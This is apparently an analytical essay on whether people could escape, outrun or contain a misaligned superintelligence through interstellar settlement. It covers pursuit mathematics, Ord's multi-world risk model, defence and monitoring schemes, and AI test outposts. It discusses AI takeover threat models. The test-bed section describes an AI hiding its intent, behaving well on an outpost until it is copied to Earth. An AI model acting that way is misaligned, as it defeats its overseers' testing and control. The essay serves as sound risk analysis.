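In Kennedy's example, as described by Centauri Dreams, a trip to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years at the initial speed of 150 km per second, and speeds double every century. People who left after 500 years would travel for 375 years and arrive in year 875. Those who left after 800 years would travel for only 47 and arrive first, in year 847. The earliest possible arrival is in year 780, after a wait of about 635 years and a trip of 145.

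Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the same 635 and 145 years, but with growth of 1.4% a year. The figures agree if the 1.4% refers to energy. Energy rises with the square of speed, so 1.4% more energy each year would double the speed in about a century.

Kennedy did not think voyagers should wait for a breakthrough. He argued that overall growth is the sum of many connected industries, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the general rate. He named economic collapse, disease and natural disasters as the main threats to growth, but did not expect any of them to stop it. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that technological growth was speeding up and would eventually become too fast to predict. Kennedy replied in his follow-up paper, *The Wait Calculation* (2013), that a supposed trend towards such a "Singularity" would not remove the trap and would probably create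 new ones.

His argument against breakthroughs is reasonable for a new engine, which affects one industry, but weak for a superintelligence, which could speed up research and manufacturing in every industry. In his example, the ship leaves after 635 years at about 0.04c because no later ship is expected to arrive before it. If an AI appeared and launched a 0.8c probe within the first 137 years of the voyage, the probe would reach Barnard's Star first.

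New technologies have brought sudden gains in speed before, even without AI. Heller fits a steady trend to 211 years of records, from an 1804 steam locomotive that moved at about one metre per second to the Voyager 1 spacecraft at 17 km per second, and finds that speeds doubled every 15 years on average. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push gram-sized sails to 0.2c with lasers, would be about 150 years ahead of that trend if it flew in 2040. Heller warns that small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly change such predictions.

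People escaping from an AI can still use the wait calculation. Suppose the AI's probe will leave *A* years from now, and the colonists leave after *t* years. The head start is *A* − *t*, so the time they have at their destination is

(A + d/u) − (t + d/v)

The colonists can't control the first bracket. The second is the total that Kennedy minimises, so the departure date that gets them to the star soonest also gives them the most time there. If the AI would take over before that date, they should leave as late as they safely can, because ships are still improving quickly enough to justify the wait. But nobody knows when the takeover would happen, and if the colonists wait too long, they will not leave at all.

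On Heller's trend, the fastest vehicles would reach 0.1c in about 2176, and a ship full of people would presumably take longer than a small probe. JordanStone cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission. In many forecasts, AI reaches or nears superintelligence much earlier. The example of a 0.1c ship with a century's head start therefore requires AI to advance very slowly or starships to advance surprisingly fast.

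If speeds grow no faster than Heller's trend, a ship that leaves before the AI exists will be slow. Fifty years of that growth would multiply Voyager 1's speed by ten, to about 170 km per second. At that speed, the ship would take about 7,500 years to reach Proxima Centauri. An AI could wait until 7,000 years after the ship left, launch a probe at 0.8c, and still get there first.

### Flying on

The colonists would gain very little time against a fast probe by never stopping. If they leave with a 100-year head start and settle at Proxima Centauri, the 0.8c probe reaches them 105 years after departure. If they fly on at 0.1c, it catches them after 114 years, and they have given up a star's energy and raw materials.

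But a moving ship would be harder to find than a colony at a known star. If the crew added 300 km per second of sideways speed after leaving the solar system, the ship would be a tenth of a light-year off its original course a century later. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine, this would use only about 1% of the ship's mass as fuel. The pursuit formula assumes that the probe knows where to go, but it would have to search for this ship.

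The AI might see the ship's engine firing, though, or look for its waste heat with large telescopes. It could also send several probes to cover the possible courses. A probe that found the ship could ram it. At 0.8c, even a one-kilogram probe would strike a ship moving at 0.1c with the energy of a 12-megatonne nuclear weapon.

### Leaving nothing behind

The colonists might instead use up or destroy resources along their route, so that their pursuers would have nothing to refuel or build with. A related paper, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), is about races between colonists rather than escape. Hanson imagines a wave of colonists who land at a star, build up their resources there, and send out more ships. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

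After many rounds of this, the people at the front descend from those who kept up the fastest average speed, because everyone who spent too long at a star has fallen behind. They put a great deal into launching ships, most of which fail. On average, only one ship from each star survives to settle another. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

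Armstrong and Sandberg read Hanson as claiming that the people in front deny their pursuers the chance to catch up. Hanson does not claim this, and he allows for later, slower waves that live on what the first one left. Armstrong and Sandberg's own objection is more serious. A launcher at home gives the probe its speed, and the probe coasts most of the way, so it needs no more fuel for a long flight than for a short one and can pass every ruined star without stopping.

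Stopping to ruin anything would also slow down the colonists. The formula for average speed in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* shows by how much. If a ship travels at speed *v* and spends *s* years at each stop, with stops *h* light-years apart, its average speed is

v ÷ (1 + vs/h)

A ship at 0.1c that stopped for 20 years every five light-years would average 0.071c. At that average speed, with a 100-year head start, it would be 7.8 light-years from Earth when a 0.8c probe caught it, compared with 11.4 light-years if it never stopped.

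Burning resources would hinder a pursuer that had to stop and build at every star. A 0.8c probe that needed 1,000 years to build its successor every ten light-years would average less than 0.01c and never catch even a slow ship. But such a pursuer would be slow whether or not the colonists burned anything, and the AI could avoid the problem by launching directly from the solar system.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) suggests that owners who could turn matter into energy might deter an invader by threatening to waste everything they had rather than let it be taken. If they carried out the threat, an invader that wanted only resources would lose by attacking, since it could not recover what it had used to get there.

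This threat might protect a very advanced civilisation, but people who left before advanced AI could not destroy a star or a planet. They could blow up their own reactors and factories, but an AI interested in the star would lose little. Nor would the threat stop an AI that feared a rival or wanted them dead, because carrying it out would weaken or kill them.

### Two ships flying apart

Flying in opposite directions would not by itself put two ships permanently out of each other's reach. If both leave Earth at 0.7c, the distance between them as measured from Earth grows by 1.4 light-years every year, which is faster than light could cover it. But each ship is still moving slower than light, so a signal sent from one can catch up with the other.

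This is a mistake, because speeds near that of light do not simply add. From either ship, the other recedes at

(v₁ + v₂) ÷ (1 + v₁v₂/c²)

which comes to 1.4 ÷ 1.49, or 0.94c. The 1.4 light-years a year is only the rate at which a gap between two objects grows when somebody else measures it. Nothing moves faster than light, and a signal sent from one ship still reaches the other. If the sender transmits ten years after departure by the clock on board, the message arrives when the other ship's clock shows 57 years.

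A harmful message or program could therefore still pass between the ships, though with long delays. A probe from Earth at 0.8c could also catch either ship. With a head start of 100 years, the ship would be caught 560 light-years from Earth. The same rule for combining speeds explains why a 0.8c probe hits a 0.1c ship at a relative speed of 0.76c, rather than the 0.7c given by simple subtraction.

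### Escape through cosmic expansion

The expansion of the universe can put people permanently out of reach, because it carries distant galaxies apart, and no signal can cross the gap if the gap grows quickly enough. Sandberg notes that expansion has negligible effects inside clusters of galaxies, where gravity holds things together, so it would not help anyone who stayed nearby. The colonists would have to go far beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours, to a galaxy they could reach but the AI's probes could not.

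Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes launched now could ever get. The distances below are to the galaxies' present positions, and the last row uses Sandberg's figure for light.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 billion light-years |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion light-years |
| 0.99c | 13.3 billion light-years |
| Speed of light | 15.4 billion light-years |

Every galaxy that a ship at 0.5c can reach is well within the reach of a probe at 0.99c. Each year the probe waits reduces its reach by less than one light-year, as galaxies near the edge move out of range. The AI would have to wait more than nine billion years for the probe's reach to shrink from 13.3 billion light-years to the ship's 4 billion. A ship at 0.8c would need a head start of more than five billion years.

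A slower group can escape for good if its head start is large enough, as Sandberg says, but no head start that people could plan for comes close. Refuelling on the way would not be enough either. According to Sandberg, a 0.5c spacecraft that stopped every billion years to regain its original speed could reach 7.5 billion light-years, about as far as a 0.8c spacecraft that never stopped. That is still well short of 13.3 billion, and an AI's probes could make stops too.

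Cosmic expansion therefore helps only a ship almost as fast as its pursuer. Near 0.99c, each extra metre per second adds hundreds of light-years to a probe's reach, whereas a century's delay reduces it by less than 100 light-years. So a ship with a 100-year head start escapes only if it is less than one metre per second slower than the probe. Sandberg similarly finds that, over a billion light-years, a gain of about a billionth of the speed of light is enough to justify launching a year later.

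Even a ship exactly as fast as the AI's probes would have trouble escaping this way. With a head start of 100 years, it could reach a shell of space that the probes could not, but the shell would be billions of light-years away and less than 100 light-years thick, about a thousandth of the width of the Milky Way. The passengers' descendants would have to keep the ship working for billions of years and stop within the shell, though nobody could measure its distance precisely enough.

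An AI might not need to chase the colonists. If it sent probes to every galaxy it could reach, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, one would probably go to the colonists' galaxy.

### When the pursuers are friendly

The same formulas apply whatever the pursuers want. JordanStone points out that a mission launched in the next couple of decades would probably travel far below the speed of light, and missions that left many years later could catch up with it. The first settlers would also be unlikely to move on quickly to another star. He suggests that once transformative AI exists (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did), people on Earth could send a faster mission and invite the settlers to join a common system of government.

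He worries that independent star systems might one day create something, such as a hostile superintelligence, that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. The settlers might be harmless when they left, but their descendants could build an AI. If later missions can reach them, leaving early does not necessarily put them beyond any agreement that people on Earth eventually make about such dangers.

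This also offers some comfort to people who would leave because they fear AI will go wrong. If it goes well, they will not have condemned their descendants to centuries of isolation. Suppose their trip to Proxima Centauri takes 425 years at 0.01c. A relief mission that left 300 years after them at 0.5c would arrive more than a century before them and could have homes ready. It could also meet them on the way with medicine and spare parts, although it would have to slow down to their speed first. Kennedy likewise suggested that voyagers might find it easier to leave if they expected others to be waiting for them or following close behind with better technology.

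JordanStone has doubts about his own proposal, which he says has "bad vibes". He also says that star systems might be easier to defend than to attack in the short term. The settlers may have left because they did not want Earth to govern them. An invitation from a much more powerful civilisation may also be hard to refuse.

If defence were easier, they could refuse, and might also fight off a hostile AI's first probes. But like the isolated settlers near Pluto, they could not tell a friendly message from a good imitation, so people who had left to escape AI would have good reason to fire on a relief ship.

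## Many settled worlds, each building its own AI

Settlers who hid from Earth's AI, outran it or fought it off could still build a misaligned AI of their own, and their distance from Earth would not protect them from it. They or their descendants would have much the same reasons as people on Earth to make AI more capable.

If one world built a misaligned superintelligence that could spread, it would endanger every other world too. Each new settlement would then give humanity another backup, but also another place where the disaster could start. This is a weakest-link risk, in which any one member's failure destroys the whole group.

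### Independent worlds and repeated chances

JordanStone based his 2025 case against interstellar travel on this problem. He looked for disasters that could destroy the future of a civilisation of any size. Most familiar ones don't qualify. A supervolcano or a nuclear war would stay on one planet, and an exploding star would harm only the systems near it. But a superintelligence, self-replicating weapons or vacuum collapse might reach everyone. His argument goes roughly like this:

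1. Some disasters can destroy every settlement, wherever they begin.
2. Settlements around different stars would act independently, because messages between them take years.
3. In any century, each settlement has some chance of starting such a disaster.
4. With enough settlements and enough centuries, one of them almost certainly will.

The last step is ordinary probability. If each settlement has a chance *q* of starting the disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one of *N* settlements does so within *t* centuries is

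1 − (1 − q)ᴺᵗ

For a given *q*, the risk depends on the number of settlements multiplied by the number of centuries. If *q* is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 settlements starts the disaster within 1,000 centuries, the same as for one settlement over a million centuries.

JordanStone thinks solving alignment on one world would not remove the danger, because he expects the most advanced weapons to eventually beat any defence. One hostile superintelligence could then destroy a galaxy that already had a friendly one. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would be especially dangerous, because it could use weapons that would destroy it too. He thinks the most likely motive for such an attack would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

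He puts the chance that a superintelligence would end a galactic civilisation at 80%, which he acknowledges is a guess. He later explained that the "probably" in his post's title meant just over 50%. The claims in his argument most open to challenge are that a failure on one world can destroy all the others, and that each world's chance of failing never gets close enough to zero.

### Stross's griefers

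The science fiction writer Charlie Stross made an earlier version of the argument in 2015, in a passage about aliens that Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Stross imagines one civilisation of "griefers", a gamers' word for players who enjoy ruining the game for others. It sends out one self-replicating probe, with instructions to copy itself, build lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology. The galaxy would then have no interplanetary civilisations for as long as its stars keep shining.

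In *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, the journalist Ryan Cooper describes a probe that finds a star with plenty of planets and takes them apart to build a swarm of solar-powered computers. The swarm searches nearby systems for oxygen or radio signals. If it finds life, it aims the star's whole output at that planet through an enormous array of lasers. According to Cooper, this weapon could hit targets hundreds of light-years away, and would need under an hour to destroy a planet as big as Earth.

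That is plausible if "destroy" means killing everyone. A star like the Sun gives off enough energy to boil away Earth's oceans in about ten seconds, if all of it reached them. Blowing the planet apart would take about a week of that output.

A misaligned AI on one human settlement could use the same method against the others. Hanson doubts that a galaxy would stay in the state Stross describes, because probes that only watched and fired might at some point start growing rapidly, and their rivals would then have little chance of stopping them. This is a good objection to the idea he was discussing, that griefers could explain the empty sky. But it wouldn't make settlers any safer, since rapidly growing machines would try to take their planets.

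### Ord's trade-off

Ord had already argued that AI risk is almost completely correlated between worlds, which would make extra worlds nearly useless against it. In a comment under JordanStone's post, he agreed that extra worlds could also make things worse. If people settled 100 billion star systems, he wrote, they would face 100 billion centuries' worth of some risks every century.

He illustrated this with a simple model. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one in a million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. If any planet survives, its people restore the others before the next century.

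Call the 10% chance *p* and the one in a million chance *q*. Humanity gets through the century if no planet destroys everything and the planets don't all fail separately. With *n* planets, the chance of losing everything is therefore

R(n) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − q)ⁿ

When both kinds of risk are small, this is very close to pⁿ + nq. Each extra planet divides pⁿ by ten and adds one in a million to nq. The table gives the risk per century in chances per million.

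| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,001 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,002 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | Almost none | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| 1 million | Almost none | 632,000 | 632,000 |

The total risk is lowest with six planets. The sixth removes nine chances in a million and adds one, while a seventh would remove only 0.9 and add one. With a million planets, the chance that none of them destroys everything is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is the 63% that Ord gives.

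Humanity would last about 14 million years on average with six planets, but about 160 years with a million. With more than about 105,000 planets, people would be in greater danger than if they had stayed on one.

Ord says the model is overly simple and that he chose the numbers arbitrarily. The next table shows how the best number of planets depends on *q* when the chance that a planet destroys only itself stays at 10%.

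| Chance per century that a planet destroys everything | Safest number of planets | Risk per century at that number | Number above which one planet would be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 9 | One in 100 million | 105 million |
| One in a million | 6 | 7 in a million | 105,000 |
| One in a thousand | 3 | 0.4% | 106 |
| One in a hundred | 2 | 3% | 11 |

In Ord's example, disasters that destroy one planet are 100,000 times as common as disasters that destroy them all. That ratio may be reasonable for disasters in general, because most cannot spread between planets. But a misaligned superintelligence could spread by building probes, so the ratio might be much smaller for AI. If each planet had a 1% chance per century of producing an AI that destroyed everyone, a civilisation of a dozen planets would be in more danger than a civilisation on one.

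### Falling risks, shared risks and dead worlds

Ord's model keeps the risks constant, and JordanStone's conclusion holds only if the risks don't fall too quickly. Suppose each of a thousand worlds has a one in a million chance of destroying everything this century, and that chance halves every century after that. The combined risk is 0.1% in the first century, 0.05% in the next, and so on, which adds up to about 0.2% over all time. Humanity would then have about a 99.8% chance of never suffering the disaster.

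But the number of worlds might also grow. If it doubled every century while each world's risk halved, the total risk would stay at 0.1% per century, and the disaster would come after 1,000 centuries on average. Each world's risk therefore has to fall faster than the number of worlds rises. Ord thinks it might not be very hard to get humanity's risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries. For 100 billion worlds to have the same total risk, each world's risk could be only one in ten trillion per century, and he is much less sure that this is possible.

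The model also assumes that each world fails independently. MichaelStJules, another commenter, compared the risk to flipping a coin without knowing whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that carefully built AI stays safe forever on every world, and a 50% chance that each world has Ord's one in a million risk per century. The chance that at least one of a million worlds fails in the first century would then be 32% instead of 63%, and the chance over all time could not exceed 50%.

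Survival would also be evidence that the AI was permanently safe. After one safe century, the chance of that would rise from 50% to 73%, and after five to over 99%. JordanStone replied that a galactic civilisation would need to know whether its coin came up heads always or only 99.9999999% of the time, and he wasn't sure how it could find out.

Many worlds may not mean many independent chances of failure. If a million worlds all ran the same AI design, they would all share any flaw in it. Ord similarly doubts that doubling the population of one star system would double the risk, because a well-governed system is safer than its most reckless citizen. He thinks the risk depends instead on how many places govern themselves independently.

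Resettlement is the least realistic part of the model when it is applied to AI. Without it, six planets with a 10% risk each would last only about 24 centuries on average, instead of 14 million years. Neighbours in the solar system could perhaps resettle a planet within a century, but resettling one across interstellar space would be much harder. Stross doubted that a habitat could maintain its own technology and culture with fewer than several million people, and a ship could carry only a small fraction of that number.

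If a planet's settlers lost control of their AI, it would also remain there and could use the planet's industry to resist resettlement. Even an AI that never left its planet would permanently remove one of humanity's backups.

### Ten worlds with one transition each

In Ord's model, the same dangers recur every century. But much of the danger from AI may come during the AI transition, the period in which a society first builds AI more capable than itself and either keeps control or loses it. A society that keeps control would have a superintelligence to help it avoid later mistakes, while one that loses control probably wouldn't get another attempt.

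Suppose that each world goes through one transition, with an invented 10% chance of failure. The danger to humanity depends on how a failure on one world affects the others.

| Number of worlds | Failures stay local | Any failure spreads to all | The first transition decides for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 99.997% | 10% |

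If failures stay local, humanity loses everything only if all ten worlds fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰. If any failure spreads, humanity survives only if all ten succeed, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the first transition determines the outcome everywhere, the number of worlds makes no difference, because a misaligned AI takes the other worlds before they can build their own AI, and a safe one prevents them from failing.

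These are extremes, and in reality some failures might spread while others might not. With ten worlds, the chance of total loss would be about 1% if one failure in a hundred spread, 10% if one in ten did, and 40% if half did. Ten worlds are therefore safer than one only if fewer than about one failure in ten would spread. For a hundred worlds, the limit is about one in a hundred.

### Travel times and head starts

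Timing partly determines which of the three applies. If a misaligned AI reached the other worlds before they had built superintelligences of their own, they would be nearly defenceless. If they already had safe superintelligences, the outcome would depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI arrives before the others build their own | The first transition decides | The first transition decides |
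| The others already have safe AI | Any failure spreads | Failures stay local |

A misaligned superintelligence could probably reach the other worlds in the solar system within months, so they would have their own superintelligences ready only if they had built them at almost the same time.

A small lead could also grow quickly. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a race to surround the Sun with solar collectors that power the building of more collectors. It estimates that after four years the leader would have about 80 times its original collector area, so a rival starting then would need to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. A commenter objected that nobody with the technology would let a competitor get so far ahead. That objection works well for countries that can watch each other closely, but less well for settlements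 that don't know what their neighbours are building.

Settlers around other stars would have more time to prepare. If two worlds were 10 light-years apart, an AI's probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 20 years to cross. News of the takeover could arrive after 10 years, leaving them 10 more. Settlers who had been developing AI slowly would then have a strong reason to hurry, which could make their own transition more likely to fail.

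The right-hand column of the earlier table assumes that a safe first AI takes responsibility for everyone. If the first world to succeed left the other nine alone, each would still go through its own transition, with some chance of failure.

### Colonies founded before and after a successful transition

Colonists who leave after Earth has built a safe superintelligence can take a copy with them. They then avoid much of the danger of developing their own with fewer specialists and less equipment than Earth had.

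Suppose again that Earth has a 10% chance of failing. If it succeeds, it founds nine colonies, and each has a 0.1% chance that its copy of Earth's AI goes wrong or that somebody replaces it with a dangerous one. Even if a failure on any world would spread to all the others, the chance of losing everything is 10.8%. Under the same assumption, the chance would be 65% if people founded the nine colonies first and each world, including Earth, went through its own transition with a 10% chance of failure.

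The lower figure depends on Earth having really succeeded. If Earth's AI had a hidden flaw, colonists would carry the flaw to every world. A 2% chance of such a flaw would add about two percentage points to the total, however many copies of the AI they made.

Earth could radio its designs and safety methods to colonies that already existed when it succeeded. But the settlers who had done most to protect themselves from a hostile AI would be refusing all messages, including those that could help with their own transition.

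The number of such colonies depends on whether people build superintelligence or spread through space first. A commenter, Sharmake, told JordanStone that superintelligence would probably come first, because AI could develop the technology for settling space much more easily than humans could alone. Sharmake added that AI would advance so quickly that rogue settlers would have little time to get out of reach. Lukas Finnveden similarly expected interstellar travel to be slow and difficult enough that people would have very capable AI first and, if they had solved alignment, plenty of time to plan.

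JordanStone hoped this was right, but worried that AI might improve people's technology faster than their judgement, leading them to send out many ships in haste. A later, faster mission could overtake these ships, but it would be in trouble if the settlers had already started building self-replicating probes.

### Defence by an aligned AI

A world with a safe superintelligence might be able to protect itself from a hostile one elsewhere. Finnveden thought defenders would probably have the advantage, because they could make a distant attacker miss by moving unpredictably.

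The numbers support him for small, mobile targets. A change of speed that would make a laser miss a station near Pluto by 40 km could make a laser fired from ten light-years away miss by about 630,000 km, which is more than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents a fuller case by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about wars between civilisations that each control a galaxy. High-speed projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but defenders only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

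Invasion ships would also have to brake, and Wiblin says their exhaust would make them visible to the defenders for thousands of years. He concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

Much of this advantage comes from the distance between galaxies. A projectile crossing 2.5 million light-years at 90% of the speed of light would give defenders about a quarter of a million years of warning, if they saw the launch. Between stars ten light-years apart, it would give them about 13 months. Millidge's defenders are also technologically mature and live in billions of habitats that keep changing course. Wiblin says people who live on planets, including us, lack that protection because anyone can predict where a planet will be.

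JordanStone expects attackers to win in the end, though he says most people he has talked to disagree. He can't think of a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its opponents and redesigns itself to beat them. But the defenders' superintelligence could study the probe too. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that a probe copying itself near a defended system would give off heat, making it easier to find. The commenter added that defenders could usually rebuild faster than the attacker could send reinforcements.

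The dispute changes if a weapon exists that nobody can stop. JordanStone's main example was vacuum collapse, and he argued that sufficiently advanced technology could trigger anything physics allows. Finnveden disagreed. Physics can describe a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg. Even so, vacuum collapse was among the possibilities that worried him most.

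*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an article by the writer Phil Torres, also says that defenders would have a large advantage, except in wars where one side has far better technology. It considers such a gap very unlikely between human groups, but a superintelligence could create one. Ten worlds might have similar technology for centuries, until one built a superintelligence and could suddenly defeat the other nine.

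To be safe from outside attack, each world would therefore need its own superintelligence, and it might destroy itself by building one. According to Wiblin, an attacker would ideally establish self-replicating machines inside the defender's territory, where they could strike at short range. A misaligned AI built by the settlers would start there, behind the defences and with access to the settlers' factories.

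If defence did work, it would also protect worlds that misaligned AIs had taken. With ten worlds and a 10% failure rate, one would fail on average, and the others could not rescue anybody still alive there.

### Monitors and a common constitution

Some people would rather stop worlds from building dangerous AI than rely on fighting it, but such a rule would be hard to enforce over interstellar distances. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a possible planet 20.4 light-years away. A message would take more than 20 years to get there, and a ship at a quarter of light speed would take about 80. Torres concludes that no central government could keep order.

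Torres doesn't think threats of retaliation would keep the peace either. With billions of possible attackers, victims might not know whom to retaliate against, and the threat would then deter no one. It would be even less use against accidents, because nobody intends to lose control of an AI.

A commenter called Buck suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law on the spot. This answers Torres's objection about delay, because a monitor that detected people building a dangerous AI could stop them without waiting for permission from Earth.

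But monitors that could be trusted with this job would be advanced AI. People could build them only after learning how to make AI safe, which would be too late for settlers who left before then. And if every monitor had the same flaw, they might all fail together or turn on the settlers. A correction sent from Earth at the speed of light would take 20 years to reach Gliese 581 d.

JordanStone lists what a system would need to prevent every disaster of this kind, and admits that parts of the list basically describe God. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way of causing such a disaster, observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, and it would have to deal with any aliens it met.

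Preventing only dangerous AI would be a smaller task. Another commenter, Jacob Watts, proposed monitors that would look only for particular threats, delete all other data they collected, and alert others instead of using force. JordanStone asked whether help could arrive in time. Help usually could not cross between stars in time, so something already there would need the power to intervene.

Ord had long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution that would forbid attacking other settlements, preparing advanced weapons for such attacks, and improperly seizing new territory. The settlers could agree to similar rules about AI before they left. But a constitution works best against deliberate acts. As Ord recognised, even worlds that all wanted to cooperate could have accidents, and with billions of worlds there would be billions of chances for one.

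Ord's answer was to make sure that almost no settlement could cause a disaster on that scale. Some would have no people and only collect energy. In others, people could live well with little technology, or inside virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. In his model, six ordinary planets and a million of these limited settlements would still have a total risk of about seven in a million, because only the six could destroy everyone.

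This would be much safer than a million ordinary worlds, but somebody would have to maintain the limits. People with little technology couldn't run a space habitat, so they would need either a planet with breathable air or machines that looked after them. Their descendants might want to learn how the machines worked. The limited worlds also couldn't defend themselves if people on one of the six ordinary planets lost control of an AI.

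### The cost in freedom

A monitor strong enough to stop a world from building AI could stop it from doing almost anything else. If a dictator or a misaligned AI took control of the monitors, people on every world might lose their freedom permanently. By Ord's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls it repugnant to suppress diversity for the sake of safety. It argues that the worst crimes in history, from the wars of religion to Stalin's purges, came from attempts to force people to be alike. It also warns that somebody might seize control of any single authority meant to keep the peace. These are strong objections to rules about how settlers live or what they believe. They are much weaker against a ban on unsafe superintelligence, because settlers who broke it could kill people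 on other worlds who never agreed to the risk.

The commenter Aviel Parrack had long opposed any strong government in space because of the risk of tyranny, but he was becoming less sure. He thought people might need one even if defenders always won, because no one could then stop a settlement that tortured its inhabitants. He imagined enforcers with great power but very narrow permission to use it, and safeguards that people could check. Nobody yet knows how to build or verify such a system.

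The ten-world example can show how large a risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Suppose Earth has survived its own AI transition and wants to found nine colonies. If each later builds its own AI with a 10% chance of failure, and any failure spreads, the chance of losing everything is 61%. Monitors that prevented such failures but had a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny would be much safer. If failures stayed local, though, the nine free colonies would put Earth in no danger, and the same monitors would add a 5% risk of tyranny for very little gain in safety.

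Earth could also avoid both risks by not founding colonies, at least for a while. JordanStone favours banning interstellar travel until people work out how to govern it. He also suggests sending out machines to collect resources and bring them home, so that civilisation could grow without creating independent worlds. Both policies would limit people's freedom too, and somebody would have to stop anyone who tried to leave.

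Using one approved AI everywhere would be less intrusive than watching everyone. OscarD, another commenter, thought security might require some conformity, but worried about its effect on liberty and on the variety of ways people could live. The effect would depend largely on what the AI controlled. Worlds could share a tested way of keeping AI safe and still have different laws, religions and families. If the AI also ran their schools and courts, its makers' values would gradually shape every world.

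The settlers would also need a way to change the rules, because nobody could foresee what people would want thousands of years later. If Earth alone could change them, it would rule every other world. If most worlds had to agree, Earth would have less power, but sending a proposal and getting a reply would take at least 200 years between worlds 100 light-years apart. A dangerous mistake in the rules might last that long before anyone was allowed to correct it.

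## A colony meant to change how AI turns out

A colony wouldn't have to survive an attack to reduce the danger from AI, if it made a misaligned superintelligence less likely to appear or helped people defeat one. But it would have to exist before Earth's AI transition was over. A colony that early would be small, so its value for this purpose depends on whether a few hundred or a few thousand people could make any difference.

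### Garrett's second world

Garrett, the astronomer who proposed AI as the great filter, wants people to settle other planets quickly and to regulate AI. Runaway AI is a poor explanation for why we see no sign of aliens, since we should be able to see the AI itself, but his remedy could still be a good one. He thinks people on a second world might survive an AI disaster on the first and could "immediately learn from these failures". He also suggests using separate worlds as "test beds", where people could study advanced AI without putting everyone at risk.

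Whether a second world would survive depends on the kind of disaster. Garrett expects rival groups to use AI as a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and fears that its rapid decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and AI. A self-supporting colony would be a good refuge from that war, but a much poorer one from the other disaster he describes, in which a superintelligence kills its makers, because that AI would still exist and could follow people to the colony.

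If an AI passed every safety test on Earth and then took over, the colonists would know that the tests were inadequate, but not what had gone wrong inside the AI, because the evidence would be on computers that it controlled. AI companies could send their training records to the colony beforehand, but the records would also give the colonists much of what they needed to build the same AI.

The colonists would also need time to use the lesson. If Earth has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and such an AI would leave the colony alone for long enough in one case in ten, the lesson helps in only 1% of futures. Smaller accidents would be more useful lessons, but people on Earth can learn from those too.

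### Testing AI far from Earth

The test beds are Garrett's most original suggestion, and they could be small enough to exist long before a city does. According to Ivliev, SpaceX has unveiled a computing satellite called AI1 that would supply its computers with about 120 kW, roughly enough for one large rack of AI chips. A rack that size can run an advanced model but could not train one.

But distance helps only with AI of intermediate ability. People can safely test an AI on Earth if it can't get out of a sealed building, while an AI that can take over an outpost may be able to leave using the outpost's ships or transmitters. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026 fall between these extremes, since they could attack over a network but could not build a rocket. Cutting the network connection would have stopped them, which is much easier than moving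 the test to the Moon.

Researchers on Earth would also want the results. They would learn little from a pass or fail alone, but if they received the AI's designs and explanations, they would have to check them for hidden dangers, as the Martian colonists would with designs from Earth.

An AI could probably work out that it was on an outpost. If it planned to take over Earth, it could behave well until somebody copied it to Earth. An outpost does have one advantage over a laboratory, because researchers could give the AI control of a whole settlement and see whether it abused that power. The settlers would then be test subjects, and their children would never have agreed to take part. An uncrewed station would avoid this problem but would not be a colony.

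### Too late on Garrett's own dates

In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Garrett puts the arrival of superintelligence at around 2040. In his 2024 paper, he says establishing a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades, possibly centuries.

NASA's plans fit the slower part of that comparison. According to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agency intends to build up power, cargo transport and communications at its lunar base between 2029 and 2032, and only then concentrate on making the base livable for astronauts. If Garrett's date is right, the second world in 2040 will be an outpost that depends on Earth.

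Garrett recognises the mismatch and uses it to help explain why civilisations die young. He hopes regulation will help, but calls it "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". A long delay would give people time to found a colony and to learn how to make AI safe. Learning to make AI safe would probably be the greater benefit, and it would not require a colony.

His later work weakens one reason for hurrying. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations might be common and long-lived but visible to us only briefly, because they soon replace any technology that we could detect. The number of years for which we could detect one is

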